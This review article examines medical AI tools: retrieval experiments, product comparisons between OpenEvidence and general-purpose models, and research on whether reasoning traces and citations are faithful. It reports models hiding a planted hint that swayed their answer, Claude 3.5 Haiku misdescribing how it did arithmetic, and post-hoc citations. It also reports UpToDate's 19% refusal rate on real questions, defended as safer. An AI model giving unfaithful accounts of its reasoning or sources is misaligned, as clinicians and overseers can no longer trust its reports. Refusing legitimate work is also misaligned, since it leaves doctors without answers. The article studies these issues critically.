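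It is less obvious why a model should leave out something it knows. Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have facts by what had happened to the evidence for them, and compared how fully the same model covered the same facts with and without retrieval:

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
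| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Answers became more complete when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. But when the search missed the evidence, Llama left out facts it had included when answering without retrieval, probably because a model given 16 passages writes mainly about what is in them. For example, if a search on apixaban returned plenty about preventing strokes and nothing about kidneys, the model might write a well-sourced paragraph on strokes and omit creatinine, which it would have mentioned without the search results.

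The middle row is harder to interpret because a missing citation may be the result of an omission rather than its cause. There is no reason to cite a passage for a fact the answer leaves out. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because the search finished before the model wrote anything. In that row, the loss was 7 points for Llama but less than 2 for GPT-4o.

A doctor would struggle to notice either loss. A wrong dose at least appears on the screen, but an answer that omits a contraindication can still seem complete.

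### Two repairs

The researchers then tried to fix the two weak stages with methods that other teams had already developed.

The first repair is to have the model answer from memory, with its reasoning, and then search with that draft instead of the question. A search engine looks for text that resembles the query, but the evidence that settles a medical question often doesn't resemble the question. A description of a feverish child with a rash, for example, shares few words with a paper on how to tell two infections apart. The draft names the candidate diagnoses, so the search can find passages about them.

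The second fix removes bad passages before the model sees them. Kim and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the students' judgements to decide whether a passage contained evidence for a question. This filter checked the top 256 search results and passed on the best of those it accepted. If it accepted none, the model answered without any passages.

They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new questions from five medical exam sets, with nine models. The models are in order of how well they did from memory:

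| Model | Correct without retrieval | Change with ordinary retrieval | Change with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
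| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repaired version scored higher than ordinary retrieval for every model, and higher than answering from memory alone for all but the two strongest. Results on 1,278 published case puzzles from the *JAMA* journals followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 points with the repaired version, and GPT-4o gained 2.0. GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 with the repaired version. The one-point losses are small enough to be due to chance.

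Both repairs have limits. The draft answer guides the search, so a wrong first guess can make the search miss the evidence that would correct it. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, and the search returned passages about parvovirus but none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. The filter also makes many mistakes, and 36% of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the *JAMA* cases were still irrelevant. Llama's exam scores had risen anyway, so a better score doesn't prove that the references are better.

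### Why the strongest models gained nothing

Retrieval can help only on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, and harm only on those it would get right. Let a be the model's accuracy from memory, g the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and h the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = g × (1 − a) − h × a

If retrieval corrected 15% of any model's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, Llama-3.1-8B, which got 55.1% of the *JAMA* cases right without retrieval, would gain about 4 percentage points. GPT-5.4, which got 85.4% right, would lose about 2 with the same search engine and passages. At these hypothetical rates, retrieval helps models whose accuracy without it is below 75% and hurts those above. In the nine-model test, the repaired system stopped helping between 76% and 78%.

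The rates will differ between models. A strong model may be better at ignoring a bad passage, which lowers h. But the questions it still gets wrong tend to be obscure, and Kim and colleagues suggest that evidence for those is harder to find, which also lowers g. GPT-5.4's 5-point loss on the *JAMA* cases implies that ordinary retrieval spoiled at least 6% of the model's correct answers. Models have improved since then, so they presumably have even less to gain from retrieval on questions of this kind.

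The restriction to "questions of this kind" is important because exam questions and published puzzles test established knowledge, which probably appeared many times in a large model's training data. They rarely depend on a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's notes. The hepatitis B experiment described earlier did depend on new information, and GPT-4 did much better when given the text of the new guideline. In the formula, a was low because the model could not have learned the new advice, and g was high because the researchers supplied the right document instead of relying on a search to find it.

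### OpenEvidence loses one comparison and wins the next

Doctors choose between finished products, and in June 2026 two studies compared products and came to opposite conclusions.

The first came from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and the University of Texas at Austin. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had posted an early version the previous December, as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final one on 12 June. It set OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general-purpose models on 500 exam questions from a public set called MedQA, 500 items from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions that NYU clinicians had really asked. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the two public sets, and the journal's *Peer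 Review File* gives the doctors' average ratings on the real questions:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

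OpenEvidence finished three questions behind Claude on MedQA and much further behind on HealthBench. Twelve doctors rated answers to the real questions without knowing which system had produced each answer, and all 12 put the general-purpose models ahead. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The doctors' ratings showed no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts.

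The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a preprint less than three weeks later. It used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. The researchers recruited 149 practising doctors from 36 states and gave them questions from their own specialties. Each doctor saw two unlabelled answers side by side and picked the better one, or called a tie, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

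The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, by the widest margin on source quality, where it scored +39. Ties were common. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%.

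### The objections to each study

The journal's reviewers had criticized the NYU study before the vendors did. Its first version used only the two public question sets. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model did all the grading, and that an OpenAI model scored highest. The public questions might also have been in the models' training data. In response, the NYU team replaced the single grader with a panel of three AI models from different companies and added the 100 real questions, with human raters judging the answers. The team now regards that test as its main evidence. The same reviewer still thought the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but used the general-purpose models through programming interfaces.

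The *Peer Review File* also shows that the team ran the two public tests on OpenEvidence in September 2025 and on UpToDate Expert AI that November, but used general-purpose models from February 2026. They put the real questions to every system in February, so those ratings are the fairer comparison in this respect too. Even so, the raters often gave the same answer slightly different scores, although they mostly agreed on whether it was acceptable.

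OpenEvidence called for a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power a competing tool and published after the company refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. OpenEvidence's complaint about style is more relevant to the results. *Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) describes the company's example, in which HealthBench marked its answer down by 20% for lacking a particular email header, and notes that the company had advertised its perfect score on the US licensing exam the year before.

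Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, objected to how the study treated refusals. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the real questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. According to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, the company's chief medical officer said that the study confused quality with "complete-sounding answers" and that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer. Sometimes it will be, but a doctor who gets no answer will probably ask another tool, and neither the company nor the study shows how many of the refused questions should have been refused.

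The main concern about the second study is OpenEvidence's part in it. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. It supplied the questions, emailed the survey to doctors and paid the participants. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence. They fixed the analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings for others to examine.

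Those safeguards reduce bias in the analysis more than in the sample. OpenEvidence wrote to 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised or preferred its style. Its lead was smaller among raters without accounts but did not disappear. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

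The scores for sources and ease of checking are weaker evidence than they look. In the main analysis, doctors saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so they were guessing at the quality of the references. Raters who saw the same pair of answers agreed on ease of checking only slightly more often than chance would predict. Feng and colleagues also ran a version that displayed the citations, and OpenEvidence still led, but they did not ask anyone to check whether a source supported its claim.

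### What the product comparisons leave open

Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of product that performed best in it. The NYU clinicians had been using the hospital's own version of GPT, and Oermann told Palmer that their questions tended to be short, while those sent to OpenEvidence were far longer. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and use it for that, so a sample of questions put to either OpenEvidence or GPT will contain many that suit that product.

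The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, though. Feng and colleagues also included 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on those as well, with a win difference of +14 on accuracy. In the NYU study, it had trailed badly on the same benchmark. OpenEvidence had nine months of updates between the two tests, and the grading method also changed. The NYU study used AI models to grade answers against a fixed checklist, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose the better of two answers. The studies don't show which of these changes mattered more.

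Neither study measures the effect of retrieval. The general-purpose models had web search switched on in both, so every system could retrieve sources. The products also differ in their underlying model, the documents they search, their hidden instructions, the length and layout of their answers, and how readily they refuse. OpenEvidence could therefore win because of its library of journals or just because doctors like its format, and it could lose because its underlying model is outdated, even if its retrieval is excellent. Isolating the effect of retrieval would require running OpenEvidence's own model with search switched off, which only the company can do.

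A third comparison favoured the clinical tools. A research network called ARISE tested systems on questions from real requests for specialist advice and counted severe errors, most of which were omissions. According to Palmer, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%. The difference is large, and a hospital choosing a product should take it seriously. But again we can't tell whether retrieval caused it, since developers also tune clinical tools in other ways.

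### A narrow question with two known guidelines

Retrieval is easier when the relevant documents are known in advance. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Tung, Le and colleagues describe a tool they built for deciding whether and when a man should have a PSA test, the blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. It searched only the European and American guidelines, which are 239 and 47 pages long. The tool first estimated the man's life expectancy from his age and illnesses, and ruled out screening if he was unlikely to live another ten years. Otherwise it retrieved passages from each guideline, drafted a separate answer from each, and combined the two.

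The team wrote 44 fictional cases and ran each one through the tool five times. The tool's advice matched at least one of the guidelines in 95.5% of runs. Five junior clinicians scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could look things up. Where the guidelines disagreed about how often to test, the tool gave both recommendations, while the clinicians generally picked one.

The clinicians were a weak comparison. With reference material available, they spent an average of 28 seconds on each case, only five more than without it, which left little time to consult a 239-page document. The tool gave the same verdict on all five runs of every case, so its 220 results amount to 44, of which 42 were correct.

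In one of its two mistakes, the life-expectancy step excluded a 72-year-old with strong risk factors before the model had read any guideline. In the other, the model called a man's PSA of 2.8 "moderately elevated" and recommended a repeat test, although the retrieved passage gave the usual threshold as 3.0. The search had worked, but the model misapplied the passage. A doctor with the passage on screen could have caught that error in seconds.

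Tung and colleagues did not test their model without the guidelines, so it is unclear how much of the 95.5% came from retrieval, how much from the life-expectancy rule and how much from the model's training. The much smaller hepatitis B experiment did include that comparison. The two studies make it likely that retrieval helps when the answer depends on a particular document and the system is certain to retrieve it. A small corpus isn't enough by itself. When Kim and colleagues restricted their repaired system to textbooks, guidelines and similar references, its accuracy on the wide-ranging *JAMA* cases fell below that of the models without retrieval.

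### Where retrieval pays

Retrieval improves accuracy most when the answer could not have been in the model's training data, as with a revised drug label or a hospital's own protocol. A strong model can probably give the American rule for reducing the dose of apixaban without retrieval, but its answer is less likely to reflect a label change made last month.

Smaller models gain on ordinary questions too, if the search is good. That matters to hospitals that won't send patient records to an outside company. When Kim and colleagues tested models on 2,019 real dermatology consultations, the hospital's rules allowed only models it could run itself. With the repaired retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B ranked a correct diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. But dermatologists who reviewed 40 cases blind found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, both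 with and without retrieval.

There is no good evidence that retrieval improves the accuracy of the strongest models on established medicine, and carelessly implemented retrieval does harm. A developer can easily test whether retrieval helps by running the same model with and without search, and should repeat the test whenever the model or the corpus changes.

A doctor may still want the sources, because she can check them and may catch enough errors to make up for the lost accuracy. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.4 was wrong 14.6% of the time from memory and 15.6% with the repaired retrieval. If nobody catches any errors in the version without sources, readers of the version with sources would have to catch about 6% of its errors to end up with equally accurate answers. With ordinary retrieval the model was wrong 19.6% of the time, and they would have to catch about 26%. Only the 6% target looks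 easy, and reaching either one depends on the system showing the right passage. More than a third of the passages cited by Kim's repaired system were irrelevant.

If the model answered from memory and the system added sources only afterward, the search results could not distract the model, but a revised drug label in the corpus would also not change its advice.

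## Whether a model's reasoning can be inspected

A tool can find the right guideline and still misapply it, as the prostate-screening tool did when it retrieved the right threshold but misjudged a PSA result. Some people therefore think a clinician needs to see how the tool got from the source to its advice, as well as the source itself. Many models now write out a reasoning trace that seems to show this. Researchers have tested whether the trace describes what produced the answer. The results in medicine are mostly discouraging, though the tests have problems too.

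### From the guideline to the patient

The dosing table supports 5 mg of apixaban for the 76-year-old woman because she meets only one of the three criteria for the lower dose. A tool that confused two units of creatinine could cite the same table for the wrong dose. If the tool shows (140 − 76) × 68 × 1.04 ÷ 203 = 22 mL/min and lists the criteria she meets, her doctor can check each number against her chart, which would help catch the error.

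The doctor may also have information that the tool lacks. Suppose the patient has lost 10 kg since she was last weighed. At 58 kg she meets two of the criteria, so her dose falls to 2.5 mg. The doctor can easily correct the dose if she can see that the tool used 68 kg.

MYCIN gave doctors this kind of record by printing the rules it had run. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) hoped for something similar from language models. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, they prompted models to imitate how clinicians reason towards a diagnosis. Many researchers have since assumed that such reasoning traces are accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on reasoning traces. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 relied on the trace as an account of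 how the model reached its answer.

### Models that people can follow by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models simple enough for people to understand directly, rather than try to explain black boxes afterwards. She says that, contrary to a common assumption, these simpler models are often just as accurate, provided that the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure.

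Her main example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool, uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well. Using more inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

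Software can find such short models by searching for the one with the lowest total of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Medicine already has hundreds of point scores that look like the results of such a search, although doctors wrote them by hand. The apixaban rule is in effect a point score: each criterion counts for one point, and patients with two or more points get the lower dose.

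Rudin suggests a legal rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative she offers would require developers to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review, the stricter rule would probably make black boxes rare in such decisions.

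This argument is hard to apply to language models. Their input is ordinary text, not a short list of measurements, and a doctor can ask them about any disease. No interpretable model can answer the same range of questions, so Rudin's rule would not exclude language models. For a narrow task such as dosing, though, a developer could have the language model extract the patient's age, weight and creatinine from the notes and have an ordinary program apply the dosing rule. The doctor could then inspect the whole calculation, although she would still have to check that the model had extracted the right numbers. But many clinical questions, such as whether to give an anticoagulant to a frail patient who keeps falling, have no agreed rule to program.

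### How researchers test a trace

A doctor cannot tell from reading a model's reasoning trace whether the model used it to reach its answer. Researchers can test this to some extent by changing something and asking the question again.

Researchers can use a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the answer switches to B and the reasoning gives only medical reasons for B, it has left out what changed the answer. In one study cited by Barez and colleagues, which was not specific to medicine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

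Another test is to remove or alter a step in the trace, or the fact in the question that the step relies on. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have mattered, or it may have been one of several reasons that were each enough on their own.

### One step in ten

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on three commercial models, using 100 MedQA exam questions. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a few words copied from the question. They then blanked out the copied words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

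The other 90% of the steps were not necessarily made up. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. If someone hides the silver hair, the other findings still point to the same disease, and a good doctor would not change her answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how many steps matter, because it misses steps that matter in combination.

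They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a further sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

The hint test gave clearer results:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer the hint suggested | Mentioned the wrong hint |
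|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

All three models usually switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when a hint pointed to it. Two of them almost never disclosed why they had switched, while Claude often mentioned the hint but still followed it. A doctor who includes her own suspicion in a question may unintentionally give the model a hint, although the study tested only blunt statements about which option was correct.

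### Right answers and weaker reasons

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and counted it as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the concepts were causal by this test.

In the researchers' worked example, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. They scored three of the model's five concepts as causal. Two of those, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function,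 were the model's conclusions and not findings in the case, so it is unclear what removing them from the question involved.

The paper's title refers to another result. When a model was right, 21% of the concepts it cited were causal, compared with 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add the medical reasons later. A simpler explanation is that a model is surer of its answers to easy questions, so removing one clue rarely changes them, while almost any edit might change a guess.

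Chance may also have inflated some of the scores. OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeat runs with the question unchanged, so when its answer changed after 28% of removals, some of those changes may have been random. Chance can't explain the result for MedGemma, which was consistent 96% of the time but changed its answer after 23% of removals.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. Differences in wording may explain some of this gap, because even the concepts a single model cited overlapped by no more than about 13% from one run to the next.

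### Changing the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 answers. They edited the questions as well as the traces. For example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness in its new trace and gave the same answer.

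The researchers made similar edits to patients' ages, sexes and symptoms. For the 11 models whose traces they could examine, the trace didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edits found it still defensible after 98.5% of them. The traces are more worrying, because they mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. Some of the omitted details, such as a patient's age, may have made no difference to the case, so the trace didn't need to discuss them.

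Xu and colleagues then cut the traces short, deleted steps or changed their order. For 12 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. Asking models to answer without a trace also made little difference. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar result on 486 medical questions, where removing any one step changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

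In these tests the model could still see the question, so it could have solved it again after researchers corrupted the trace. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) made this less likely by requiring an immediate answer after each edit. It tested two medical models that read scans, changing a single clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body. The answer changed to the one the edit implied in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When LLaVA-Med received the same edited text as outside evidence, the figure was only 33.3%. The way researchers present an edit can therefore determine whether a trace appears to affect the answer. Swapping left and right was the edit least likely to change the answer, which is a serious weakness in a tool for reading scans.

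None of these studies used full patient records. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews ways of scoring clinical reasoning and calls faithfulness the weakest area. It found only one clinical study that removed pieces of evidence to see whether they mattered. The studies described here make at least four, but they all rely on exam questions or short questions about images, and most of the models are small or have since been superseded. A model that can recall the answer to an exam question hardly needs a trace, but it may have to work through a complicated case step by step. Nobody has yet shown whether traces are more faithful in such cases.

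### What an incomplete trace is good for

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test, arguing that a trace has to compress a huge calculation into a few sentences and so can be incomplete without being false. They studied general questions that require several linked facts. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Hints could also affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the trace never mentioned them. When models had more room to write, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

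Limited space is unlikely to fully explain the medical results. Afolabi and colleagues limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens, and it still mentioned hints far more often than the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous in high-stakes work, but they agree that a trace can be faithful without describing every internal step.

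Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but point out that it may still help a reader check that answer. In the apixaban calculation, for example, if the trace gives the patient's age as 67, her doctor can see the mistake whether or not the model used that line to choose the dose. People don't fully disclose their reasoning either. Medical schools grade trainees' written reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues note that the scoring tools are generally based on the assumption that it reflects how the trainee thought.

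A doctor can use a model's reasoning trace as a worked answer, provided she checks it and isn't simply persuaded by it. She shouldn't treat it as evidence of how the model will handle her next patient. A trace is also a poor guide to what the model ignored, since she can't check an influence that never appears in the text.

### The same problem with citations

A citation can be unfaithful too, even when it supports the claim. A tool may generate a dose from its training and then retrieve a guideline that agrees. The reader would see the same answer and link if the tool had based the dose on the guideline. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation, and they consider citations unfaithful by design if the system adds them after writing the answer.

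To look for it, they copied a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, into a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant, and in 12% when it was chosen at random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. About 14% of citations changed in this way on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9% on a third set and 3% on a set based on web pages.

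Khan and Bhuyan's controls also showed that part of the original test was misleading. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for passages that the answer already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan found that their model always cited such passages again, even when nobody had planted anything, so a high rate there doesn't show that the planted text had any effect. They also tested three models trained by rewarding correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from.

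A citation that follows pasted words shows that the model picks sources partly by matching text, but not that the answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers come from memory more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They chose a fact that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that uses the passages should repeat the false fact, while one that answers from memory will give the original.

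Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within one family of models, the rate tended to rise with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Models were also more likely to answer from memory when the false date was further from the true one. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to their other claims. Automatic checks of support did not distinguish claims made from memory from the rest.

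In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in that family gave a more helpful answer, which included both the date in the passage and the date it remembered and flagged the source as apparently wrong. A doctor would want a clinical tool to do the same if its copy of a drug label contained a misprint.

She can't run this test during an appointment, but a hospital could run it before buying a tool that accepts the hospital's own documents, by loading an altered apixaban table. The alteration should be plausible, such as 2.5 mg in place of 5 mg, because a good tool should reject a dose like 50 mg even if it's in the table.

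### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

All of these tests infer what happened inside a model from its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A single unit in a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the original but is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or high blood pressure. Software then maps which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

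This resembles the imitating programs that Babic and colleagues criticised. Lindsey and colleagues treat the map only as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

In one of their cases, the researchers described a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which other symptom to ask about, and it answered visual disturbances. The question never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure, but features for preeclampsia were active inside the model. Her pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers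 suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

This is much better evidence of how the model reached its suggestion than a written trace. The method can also reveal when a model misdescribes its own work. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored shortcut for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it did this, it described the standard method of carrying digits.

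However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the map showed only a small part of what the model did. They chose textbook cases with a clear diagnosis. In a less clear case, where a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but they couldn't tell from the map whether it had weighed heart failure against a heart attack or was just following a loose association. They warn that the tools aren't good enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

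A clinician can't use this method herself, because she would need access to the model's weights and would have to know how to read the maps. A developer could use it on her behalf, for example to check whether kidney function affects the model's advice on anticoagulants. But a good result for one patient would not guarantee that the model reasons the same way about another.

### Searching the training data

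OLMoTrace looks for the origin of a model's answers by searching its training data for the same wording, and does not trace the steps behind them. It has to search 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds, so its developers built an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the entries left to search, and finding a phrase takes about 42 comparisons.

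The software looks for the longest match starting at each word of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can begin or end in the middle of a sentence because the software compares only wording. In an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model writes about the singer Celine Dion, and one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

A match could show a doctor that a phrase in an answer also appears in an old drug label, which would be a good reason to check for a newer one. It can't show that the model learned the dose from that label or how the model applied the dose to her patient. A search for wording as common as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" would probably return drug labels, guidelines and forum posts, and she would still have to open the current label to check the dose.

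## Whether clinicians check sources and catch errors

A doctor can catch a wrong dose by reading the apixaban table shown beside it. Researchers know a fair amount about who uses tools that offer such sources and what those users ask, but much less about what doctors do with the references.

### Who asks, and about what

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use one of these services, OpenEvidence. The study covered about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who sent the service some 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of roughly 285 each. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period.

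Treatment questions made up 33.1% of the queries and diagnostic questions only 13.9%, according to *OpenEvidence*, a Swiss doctor's summary of the study (Jeannot, 2026). Jeannot points out that most published tests of these tools use diagnostic puzzles or exam questions, so researchers have tested the most common use least.

Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. An emergency physician who asks about a heart drug is doing her ordinary job, so that figure should be interpreted with care, but a surgeon who asks the same question may not notice a wrong dose. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) also reports that physicians within ten years of graduating were the heaviest users, using the service about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

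In an editorial published with the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a citation does not validate an answer. As Jeannot summarises their point, the tool may have misinterpreted the source, or the source may not apply to the patient. They also asked whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that builds clinical judgement.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company. These ties would be more troubling if the study had evaluated the tool's answers, but it counted users and sorted their questions. It did not measure the accuracy of the answers or patient outcomes.

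### How often anyone opens the source

Few studies have directly measured how often clinicians open an AI tool's citations. The closest figures are for other groups of readers and other kinds of links.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than 1% of members of the public who saw a Google AI Overview clicked a link to check it. Doctors probably check more often, because they have more reason to and more training in reading papers.

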